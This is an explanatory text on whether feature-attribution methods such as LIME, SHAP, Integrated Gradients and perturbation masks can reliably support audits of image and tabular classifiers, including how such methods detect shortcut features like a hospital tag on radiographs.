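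SHAP still requires deciding what it means for an input to be "off". In principle, it averages the model's output over values that the missing inputs could plausibly take, given the remaining inputs, but most versions treat the inputs as independent and so combine values that may never occur together.

### Fit and repeatability

Ribeiro and colleagues recommend estimating how well the linear formula fits the altered versions and showing this to the user. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the formula reproduces. A good fit does not show that an individual score is right for the auditor's question. The equally weighted formula for the small network has an R² of 0.985, but it gives x₂ a score of zero even though removing x₂ changes the output by 1. The formula with coefficients 7 and −1 fits its three versions perfectly, but predicts 2 instead of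 0 for the fourth.

A surrogate can also fit well on average but poorly close to the input. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a small neural network on a two-dimensional task and picked 50 inputs where it was undecided between two classes. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probabilities and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 near the input. Only 4.3% of the test samples lay that close, so the average mostly reflected inputs further away. The network's output probably changes fastest around undecided inputs, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

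In another experiment, Burger used census records and kept the model and the input fixed while varying only the sampling. Drawing a second sample from the same pool of similar records changed the top-ranked feature in 8% of 250 cases. Shuffling the columns, which breaks the links between fields such as occupation and working hours, changed it in 16% to 20% of cases. The error on nearby real records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so an auditor who checked only the fit would have missed the change.

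LIME samples at random, so two runs on the same image can also rank the patches differently. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured this for a classifier of scanned documents by comparing the rankings from repeated runs. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| How the image was divided | Agreement between runs | R² |
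|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Boxes around text | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Boxes around text plus a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

More samples made the rankings more consistent, but images with many patches needed far more samples. Quickshift, the default segmentation method in LIME's image software, gave a better fit than SLIC but much less repeatable rankings, so an auditor needs figures for both fit and repeatability.

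How an image is divided into patches also affects what LIME can find. Many of these documents carry an identification code that reveals the class, and earlier studies found that models lose much of their accuracy when the code is obscured. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 images. When the patches were boxes around the text, LIME ranked the code first in 15 images. With SLIC, the code was among the top five patches in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39th. SLIC tends to merge a small code with the surrounding background, and it could do the same to a hospital's tag.

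### What should replace the missing part?

Removing a patch from an image means filling it with something else, because the network needs a number for every pixel, and the filling may itself affect the output. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. LIME would count that change as evidence that the irrelevant patches had supported the diagnosis.

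Sridhar and colleagues propose a simple remedy, a linear correction to the classifier's output scores, fitted so that masked images get the same class as the intact ones. This improved the rankings from LIME and SHAP on brain scans. But the explanations then describe the corrected classifier, which is not quite the one the hospital uses. The correction is also fitted to images whose masks cover the tumour, and "healthy" might be a reasonable answer for these.

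A different remedy is to choose a better fill. *LIMEtree* (2020) found that filling patches with black instead of their mean colour changed LIME's explanation of a photograph of a husky, even with the same random masks. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight simple fills on a photograph that a network had classified as "band-aid". None led LIME to rank the plaster first. A simple fill may fail because it resembles what it replaces, or because the outline of the patch still reveals the object. When Lindl and colleagues used a generative model to paint in a realistic background, LIME did rank the plaster first.

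Realistic fills also have problems. The generative model sometimes reconstructed the hidden object from traces at its edge, so Lindl and colleagues had to enlarge the masks by a few pixels. Agreement between runs was slightly lower than with ordinary LIME (0.852 against 0.889, on a scale from 0 to 1). It is unclear which explanation of the plaster image is right. The network's gradient suggested that the plaster mattered, but a person's expectation that the plaster should rank first is weak evidence about the network.

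Altering a row in a data table can produce an impossible record. When Burger added random noise to census records, about 73% of the results broke a physical constraint, usually because a capital gain or loss became negative. Preserving the correlations between fields did not help. LIME's own sampler, applied to a different set of fields, broke such constraints in only 0.2% of rows, but an anomaly detector flagged 36% of its rows as unusual, compared with 10% of real records.

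In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) specified such constraints for network traffic records. For example, a maximum cannot be smaller than the corresponding mean. They proved that if two models agree on all inputs that obey the constraints, a method that queries only those inputs must explain both models identically. A method that also queries impossible inputs can explain them differently, although the models would never differ in use.

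El-Mahmoud and colleagues then repaired LIME's samples so that they obeyed the rules. In six of twelve comparisons, standard LIME had chosen the same top features on every run, but with the new samples, the average overlap between runs in those six cases fell from 1 to 0.575. The researchers changed the sampling method and repaired the samples at the same time, so it's unclear which caused the drop.

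### Searching for the smallest effective mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, replaced random masks with a search for one good mask. The mask m gives each pixel u a number between 1, which leaves it untouched, and 0, which deletes it completely, usually by blurring. The search minimises

λ₁ Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ Σ_u |∇m(u)|^β + f_c(x altered by m)

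The first term grows with the deleted area. The second grows when neighbouring pixels have very different mask values, so it favours smooth shapes. The third is the model's score for class c on the altered image. A low total means deleting a small, smooth region has greatly reduced the score.

The reverse version looks for the smallest region that preserves the score when everything else is blurred. Apart from a smoothness term, it minimises λ Σ_u m(u) − f_c(x altered by m). Both versions optimise the mask by gradient descent, so they need white-box access.

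An unrestricted search tends to exploit quirks of the network. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask contained fine swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp artefacts to the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. Such masks resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. To avoid them, Fong and Vedaldi compute the mask at low resolution, penalise roughness and shift the image by a few random pixels at each step, so that the mask cannot depend on exact pixel positions.

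The fill matters here too. Fong and Vedaldi considered a constant colour, random noise and blur, and preferred blur because the other two more easily create sharp contrasts that the search can exploit. They also simplified the finished masks and applied them to 5,000 images, using each fill in turn. The class score fell quickly with all three, which is good evidence that the masks did not depend on one fill.

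The masks can correct a misleading heatmap. Another method had highlighted the rear bumper in a photograph of a truck, but blurring the bumper raised the "truck" score from 0.717 to 0.850. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask marked a spoon instead of the jar of sauce, and editing the image by hand confirmed that hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar did. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the training images for this class contain more spoons than jars.

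### Extremal perturbations

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ have no natural values, and changing them changes the mask. Suppose a mask can only delete an input of the small network completely or leave it alone, each deletion adds a penalty of λ, and there is no smoothness term. Deleting nothing gives a total of 8, deleting x₁ gives λ + 1, deleting x₂ gives λ + 9 and deleting both gives 2λ. If λ is below 1, the best mask deletes both inputs. Between 1 and 7 it deletes only x₁, and above 7 it deletes nothing. When λ is below 1, x₂ therefore appears in the mask as if it supported the output, although deleting it alone raises the output.

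Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore fix the area of the mask in advance. Among sufficiently smooth masks that preserve, say, 10% of the image, they look for the one that gives the highest class score. They repeat this for several areas and report the smallest area whose best mask reaches a chosen score, such as the score of the original image. In the small network, x₁ is the best single input to preserve, regardless of the penalty on mask size.

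The result is better read as the smallest smooth mask the search found that reaches the chosen score. A smaller one may exist, despite the definition, because Fong and colleagues tried only six areas between 5% and 80%, and gradient descent may miss the best mask for a given area. For a photograph of a porcupine, preserving about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole image. Similarly, the small network gives 9 for x₁ alone and 8 for both inputs together.

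### What a tested mask establishes

A mask from LIME or Meaningful Perturbations represents a change that has already been tested on that particular input. If blurring the hospital's tag in an image lowers a patient's pneumonia score from 0.9 to 0.3, the score depended on what that region showed, relative to a blur. An auditor can repeat the test by running the model on the original and blurred images.

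But the blurred radiograph may be unlike any image the classifier will be given in the hospital. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) also looks for minimal sufficient sets of pixels, and nearly all of its masked images fall outside the normal range of images. Swapping a marker, as DeGrave and colleagues did, gives a more realistic image, and their control with random patches also works for blurring.

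Other masks may work equally well. Shitole, Li and colleagues (*One Explanation is Not Enough*, 2020) divided photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal regions that kept at least 90% of a network's confidence. They report an average of about two such regions per image when the regions could not overlap, and about five when they could share one patch. Their breakdown shows only one region for most images, so the averages may overstate how common alternatives are. Still, if an image has a second region, a mask that preserves the score without the tag does not show that the tag was irrelevant.

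Even when a region is enough on its own to produce a classification, adding more of the original image can change that classification. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) describes a set of pixels that a network classified as "ladybug", as it did the full photograph. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the classification to "newt". In another case, the network classified the sufficient pixels as "washbasin" with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image. An auditor who receives such a region should therefore ask for its confidence score as well as its label.

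The result of any of these tests at one input may not hold at another. Setting x₂ to zero raises the small network's output at (3, 1) but lowers it from 4 to 3 at (1, 3).

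## How far does one local explanation support a claim about the model?

A model's counterfactual behaviour is what it would output if a stated part of the input were different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the scores of some popular methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot on their own support claims about this behaviour for neural networks in general. For example, if a heatmap from one of these methods gives the hospital's tag a high score for pneumonia, an auditor cannot conclude from that score alone that a different tag would have lowered the patient's pneumonia score.

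### Different models with the same score

A model with a single input t is enough to show the problem. Suppose the baseline is t = 0, the actual input is t = 1, and there are three candidate models:

f(t) = t

g(t) = 3t − 2t²

h(t) = t − t²

With one input there is only one score, and completeness requires it to equal the change in output from the baseline. Every complete method therefore gives f and g a score of 1 and h a score of 0.

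| Model | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 1 | t = 1.1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| h | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.11 | 0 |

Near the input, increasing t raises f but lowers g, so reading a score of 1 as "more t means a higher output" would be wrong for g. A model that always outputs 0 would get the same score as h, even though h's output changes as soon as t moves away from 1.

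A zero score therefore does not show that a model ignores a feature. For h, it shows only that the output is the same at t = 0 and t = 1. With several inputs it shows even less, because a feature's effects can cancel along the path from the baseline, as those of x₂ did in the small network. Bilodeau and colleagues found this mistake in a study of clinical trials, which inferred from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival.

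Models that are identical near the input can also have different scores. For example, a model could equal t from t = 0.8 upwards and, below that, fall in a straight line to −4 at t = 0. It is identical to f near the input, but its score is 1 − (−4) = 5.

### What the theorem proves

Bilodeau and colleagues treat interpreting an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user sees only the attribution scores and has to choose between two descriptions of how the model might behave near the input, such as "the output does not respond to the tag" and "the output responds by at least ε".

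Two numbers measure how well this works. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the least favourable model that fits the description. Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, while someone who always rejects gets 0 and 1. Guessing always gives a total of 1, and the theorem is that no way of reading the scores can guarantee more:

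specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The result covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity requires that when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The setting must also meet two conditions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must include models that behave as described near the input and continue outside the neighbourhood in two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and for them the scores do reveal the behaviour.

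The proof extends the one-variable examples. For any behaviour near the input and any target score, one can build a model that depends on only one feature, behaves as chosen near the input, and changes outside that neighbourhood so that its output at the baseline gives the target score. Linearity reduces this to a one-variable problem, and completeness determines the score. Building one such model for each of the two descriptions, with the same target score, gives two models with identical scores but different behaviour near the input.

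Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two practical tasks. The first is recourse, or finding out whether someone should raise or lower a feature, such as a credit score, to get a better decision. The second is detecting whether the output responds to a feature that should not matter, such as a watermark on an X-ray. For both tasks, complete and linear scores cannot guarantee better results than guessing.

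### Tests on eight datasets

A theorem about the worst-case model does not show how well the methods work on ordinary trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three consisted of small images. The networks reached average accuracies of 80% to 99% on the image datasets.

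For 20 test examples per dataset, the team varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the model's output at 20 points. This showed whether increasing the feature raised the output and whether the output was unusually responsive to it. They then tried to predict both properties from the attribution scores, using 40 cut-offs.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, all five methods stayed close to random guessing.

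The image result is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it appears. The team treated each pixel as a separate feature and tested a sample of ten, whereas an auditor would add together the scores of the many pixels that a hospital's tag covers. The theorem also holds for groups of features, but the experiments do not measure how often a group's total would mislead in practice. The experiments also tested small changes to the input, while Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline that is usually far from it.

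### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on enough changed inputs to answer it. They prove a guarantee for detecting whether a model responds to a feature. Suppose that the output cannot change by more than L times the change in the feature, and that the auditor wants to catch any response of at least ε within a distance δ of the input. With n random queries there are no false alarms, and the probability of catching a response is

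1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

By this formula, if L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect a response 92% of the time. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries when ten pixels can all vary. The auditor also needs a value for L, which is hard to establish for a deep network.

A specific question takes far less computation to answer. Testing whether one particular replacement tag changes the score of one radiograph takes two runs of the model, and repeating the test on 1,000 radiographs takes 2,000. A single clear change is enough to refute a supplier's claim that the classifier never uses the tag, provided that a control patch, like the one DeGrave and colleagues used, does not have the same effect. Estimating how often the tag matters requires many radiographs.

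### How much signal the scores carry

Attributions can still be informative despite the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed a simple family of one-variable models, axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. Under their conditions on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution score disagreed with the slope at the input for 25% to 50% of the models. The sign was therefore right more often than not, but an error rate of at least one in four is too high to support an audit finding.

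The theorem does not apply to plain gradients when changes to the input are very small. The gradient is the slope at the input. It is −1 for both g and h, correctly predicting that both fall as t increases. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for small enough changes, a test based on the gradient can tell responsive from unresponsive models without error, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot. This result does not cover replacing a tag, which changes many pixels by large amounts, and saturation can still make the gradient miss the effect of removing evidence.

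*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) reports more favourable results on a benchmark with a known answer. Katakam wrote formulas that assigned labels using only five or six of 20 input features, trained networks on the labelled data, and compared each method's ranking of the features with the formula's ranking. The first number in each cell below is the rank correlation, where 1 is perfect. The second is the share of the total score that went to features with no influence on the label.

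| Method | Linear task | Non-linear task | Interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.64; 16.0% | 0.51; 40.9% | 0.47; 49.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56; 24.5% | 0.40; 45.3% | 0.43; 52.6% |
| LIME | 0.70; 17.2% | 0.36; 61.9% | 0.23; 62.9% |
| Gradient times input | 0.52; 29.9% | 0.40; 46.1% | 0.43; 53.6% |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71; 6.6% | 0.52; 24.4% | 0.53; 40.2% |

AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method, which filters the gradient to keep directions that matter across the training data. If a method scored all 20 features equally, 75% of the total would go to irrelevant features in the first two tasks and 70% in the third. Every method did better than that, so the scores are informative. But LIME did only slightly better in the interaction task, and a user could not have known this from its good result on the linear task.

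The benchmark's weakness for audits is that its correct answers come from the labelling formula, not from the trained network. Katakam added random noise when assigning the labels, and the networks still fitted their training data perfectly, so they may have learned to use some irrelevant features. A score on such a feature could be faithful to the network even though the benchmark treats the feature as irrelevant. Experiments with planted shortcuts reduce this problem because researchers can check what the network relies on. Katakam also took absolute values, so the results don't show whether a method gets the direction of an effect right.

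### Features with no link to the label

An attribution can describe a model's formula correctly and still mislead an auditor about the data. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) show this in *Explainable AI needs formalization* using suppressor variables, which are features that carry no information about the label on their own but help a model remove noise from another feature.

In the simplest example, Y is the label, X₂ is a feature independent of Y, and the other feature is X₁ = Y − X₂. A model that outputs X₁ + X₂ recovers Y exactly. If Y is 1 and X₂ is 4, then X₁ is −3. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero gives −3 to X₁ and 4 to X₂, so the feature that is independent of the label gets the higher score.

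Haufe and colleagues suggest that a model could use age to predict a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model would use age to correct the reading. Lighting could play the same role in images. A pneumonia classifier might use the brightness of an empty corner to correct for the radiograph's exposure, and a heatmap would then highlight the corner.

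A linear classifier can give a suppressor a large weight. In another of their examples, X₁ contains the label plus noise, and X₂ contains only noise correlated with the noise in X₁. If the correlation is c and the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best linear classifier gives X₂ a weight of −c × s₁/s₂ for every unit of weight on X₁. With c = 0.8 and s₁ twice as large as s₂, the uninformative feature's weight is 1.6 times as large in magnitude as the informative one's.

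Whether the model "uses" X₂ depends on what the auditor changes. Editing X₂ in the input while leaving X₁ alone changes the output by the same amount. Across real cases, however, X₁ changes whenever X₂ does, and the output does not vary with X₂. Haufe and colleagues therefore warn that a high score for a protected attribute, such as gender or race, does not necessarily mean that the model bases its decisions on it. Deleting the attribute could do harm, because a model left with only X₁ would have outputs that vary with X₂.

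Haufe and colleagues argue that a non-zero score should imply a statistical association between the feature and the label. They list LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP among the methods that fail this requirement, based partly on proofs in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular methods did poorly by the same standard.

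The requirement is too strict for someone who only wants to know what the model computes, since the formula X₁ + X₂ contains X₂, but it is reasonable for a doctor who takes a highlighted region as a sign of disease. An auditor can cover both cases by checking, over many real examples, whether the feature is associated with the label and whether the model's output varies with the feature.

### Checking heatmaps with random weights

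A heatmap is no use to an auditor if it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test for this. The tester replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and computes the heatmap again. If the new heatmap closely resembles the original, the method is probably highlighting features of the image, such as edges, regardless of the model. The best-known failure was guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

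Researchers then began to use the test to rank methods, assuming that a bigger change in the heatmap was better. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is wrong. One reason is that a heatmap of pure random noise looks completely different every time, so it gets an almost perfect result. The test therefore favours methods with noisy heatmaps, including plain gradients.

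Second, testers usually start randomising at the output, so the lower layers stay intact for much of the test. If those layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, and a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in such a network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful heatmap should also have changed little.

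Binder and colleagues also compared the ranking with the results of a different test on 1,000 photographs. They blurred the regions that each method scored highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than both under randomisation. Several of these researchers helped develop LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their argument about noise is mathematical and does not depend on it. They would keep the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the heatmap.

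Other objections concern how testers prepare the heatmaps and choose the task. According to Binder and colleagues, Integrated Gradients failed the original test, which discarded the signs of the scores, but passed when other researchers kept the signs. They also report that in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, some methods seemed to fail because of the task rather than because they ignored the weights.

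Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two fixes for the original test. One averages each heatmap over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing heatmaps, which narrowed the gap between the best and worst methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network. The other randomises the whole network and measures whether the heatmap becomes more disordered, so it needs no similarity score. With this version, no method was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, still includes the original test alongside later versions.

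### Deletion tests

Deletion tests, like the one Achtibat and colleagues used for AttnLRP, remove features in order of their scores and track the model's confidence. A steep early fall suggests that the ranking is faithful. An insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and adds features back.

As with LIME, the choice of fill affects the result, and confidence may fall only because the altered image is unfamiliar. ROAR (remove and retrain) deals with this by training a new network on data from which the highest-scoring features have been removed. If the new network is much less accurate, those features contained information needed for the task. When Katakam applied ROAR to data on incomes and credit card defaults, the five methods all scored about 0.4 and differed by less than 0.01, although they had looked very different on artificial data.

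But ROAR replaces the network the auditor was asked to examine. If a new network does well without the tag, it may be recognising the hospital from other features, and the original may still depend on the tag. ROAR is better suited to comparing attribution methods than to judging one finished model.

Deletion tests do not detect suppressor variables either. In the example above, setting X₂ to zero changes the output from 1 to −3, so the test confirms X₂'s high score. Faithfulness tests may also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey's survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), cites research in which several popular tests correlated only weakly, so a method ranked first by one test was often ranked last by another.

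Even a good average result on a deletion test says little about any single score, such as the tag's.

### When methods disagree

Sarpong and Commey report an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement often reflects different questions and not errors. They propose four steps before calling it a real conflict:

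1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, such as pixels or patches.
2. Compare their baselines and what each method puts in place of a missing feature.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps do not explain it.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that scores from complete and linear attribution methods do not determine how a model behaves near an input. This would hold even if every such method returned the same numbers. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem too broadly, as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable.

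Agreement between methods is therefore also weak evidence. All complete methods give g a score of 1, and all of them would mislead someone who wanted to know what happens when t increases. Two methods with the same properties do not provide independent confirmation.

Explanation methods can also be biased towards certain tokens or positions. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two language models to classify 20-token sequences with random labels, so that no token or position could help predict the label. They then recorded which token each of six methods scored highest. When the sequences consisted of full stops and commas, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first position for one of the models. Integrated Gradients was less biased towards any position, but gave its highest score to full stops more often than to commas.

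Part of this bias may come from the models, since a network trained on random labels can still respond more to some positions than others. But the methods disagreed about the same trained network, so Kamp and colleagues conclude that at least some of the bias comes from the methods. An auditor can use the same set-up as a control. If a method also favours the corner of the image in a network trained on shuffled labels, a bright corner in the pneumonia classifier's heatmap is less informative.

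### What a sound attribution report contains

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for anyone who publishes or relies on attributions. For the hospital's tag, the entries might look like this:

| Item | Possible entry for the pneumonia classifier |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Network version; raw pneumonia score, before conversion to a probability |
| Features and display | Pixel scores added up over the tag; signs kept; no blurring |
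| Baseline | A blurred copy of the same radiograph |
| Meaning of "absent" | Blurred, with the blur radius stated |
| Path or sampling | Straight line with 300 points |
| Formal properties | Complete and linear, so the impossibility theorem applies |
| Approximation error | Gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output |
| Sanity check | Whether the heatmap changed when all the weights were randomised |
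| Faithfulness and stability | Deletion curve, with the fill stated; change in scores after adding slight noise |
| Known failure modes | Possible suppressors; unfamiliar images along the path |

The sanity check needs the most care because of the later objections to it. The auditor should keep the signs of the scores, report only whether the heatmap depends on the weights, and not treat a larger change in the heatmap as a better result.

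These entries would let another person reproduce the heatmap and see which assumptions it rests on. But an auditor could complete all ten without testing whether the tag affects the diagnosis. A sound report should also state the claim as a counterfactual, such as "replacing this hospital's tag with the NIH's lowers the pneumonia score", and give the result of making that change. It should include the number of radiographs, the size and direction of the changes, and the effect of swapping control patches of the same size. If the heatmap and the swap support different conclusions, the auditor should rely on the swap, because it measures the claimed effect.

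## Can explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected?

Swapping a hospital's tag can show whether a classifier depends on it, but an auditor has to suspect the tag first. Such a tag can act as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. Many papers call shortcuts spurious signals or "Clever Hans" features, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Measuring accuracy may not expose them because the test data often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out.

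### Snow, author names and a copyright tag

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the model's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

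| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nobody had told the students about the snow, so at least 13 of them discovered it during the second viewing. But snow is easy to recognise, and 12 students had thought of it without any explanation. The study also had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without LIME, so some of the improvement may come from the second look.

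In another experiment, people recruited online compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One relied on details such as author names and scored 94.0% on posts from the same collection, while a cleaned version scored 88.6%. On web pages about religion, the first scored 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%. Participants who saw the words behind each prediction usually chose the cleaned version. They did not need to know about the shortcut in advance, because an author's name is obviously a poor reason to call a post atheist.

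*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a shortcut that nobody had planted. The researchers applied LRP to a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that uses hand-designed image features. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs, the two models recognised horses about equally well, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5% respectively. But the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag.

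The team then edited the photographs. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag barely affected the neural network. The heatmaps led the researchers to the tag, and the edits showed that the classifier depended on it.

### Clustering heatmaps with SpRAy

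Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a person can easily miss a pattern that occurs in only some images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps into groups:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of one class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 × 20 squares.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
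4. Look for groups with many links inside them and few to the rest.
5. Inspect examples from each group.

The fourth step uses a matrix W, which has a 1 wherever two heatmaps are linked and a 0 elsewhere. A second matrix D lists how many links each heatmap has, and SpRAy computes the eigenvalues of

L = D − W

The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. For example, suppose three heatmaps are all linked to one another, and two others are linked only to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. Real groups are rarely so separate. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins these two, the second eigenvalue rises to about 0.08, but the large jump to the next one still indicates two groups. Researchers call this jump an eigengap. (In practice, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which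 lets them compare classes of different sizes.)

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs. In one, the relevance fell on the horse and rider, and in another it fell on hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping course. The other two groups contained the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate these groups.

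SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so the team had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders. In some aeroplane photographs, the relevance fell on this padding, which was usually plain blue sky. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output. This is better evidence than the wolf study that explanations can reveal an unsuspected shortcut, because the researchers did not know about this one either.

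SpRAy combines many local explanations into a claim about a dataset, such as "in one group of these horse photographs, most of the relevance falls on the tag". A person still has to work out what the members of a group have in common. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) made this easier on large datasets by plotting each heatmap as a point in two dimensions. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), SpRAy also lacks a statistical test of whether a pattern holds across the dataset.

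### Planting shortcuts to see what the methods miss

Success stories can't show how often explanations miss a shortcut, since nobody reports the shortcuts that remain hidden. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore planted shortcuts themselves. Their networks sorted hand radiographs into five age groups, knee radiographs into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. In each experiment, they added one of three signals to the training images of one class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

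To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they calculated a spurious score. They took images that had no signal and that the network did not assign to the chosen class, and then added the signal. The score is the proportion that the network now assigned to that class:

score = P(class j with the signal | not class j without it)

If 180 of 200 such radiographs switch to "pre-puberty" when someone adds the tag, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues classed a network as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The experiments therefore do not cover networks that rely moderately on a shortcut.

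This score is a direct test of dependence, much like DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap, but an auditor can calculate it only after deciding which signal to add. Adebayo and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations could help before that point. They used three measures, each of which compares two explanations:

- The known-signal measure (K-SSD) compares a spurious network's heatmap for an image with the signal to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the signal. Higher is better.
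- The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) compares the heatmaps of a spurious and a normal network for an image without the signal. It represents an auditor who does not know the shortcut and sees only ordinary images. Lower is better, because nothing will alert the auditor if the heatmaps look the same.
- The false-alarm measure (FAM) compares the heatmaps of the two networks for an image with the signal. Lower is better, because a high value means that the normal network also appears to use the shortcut.

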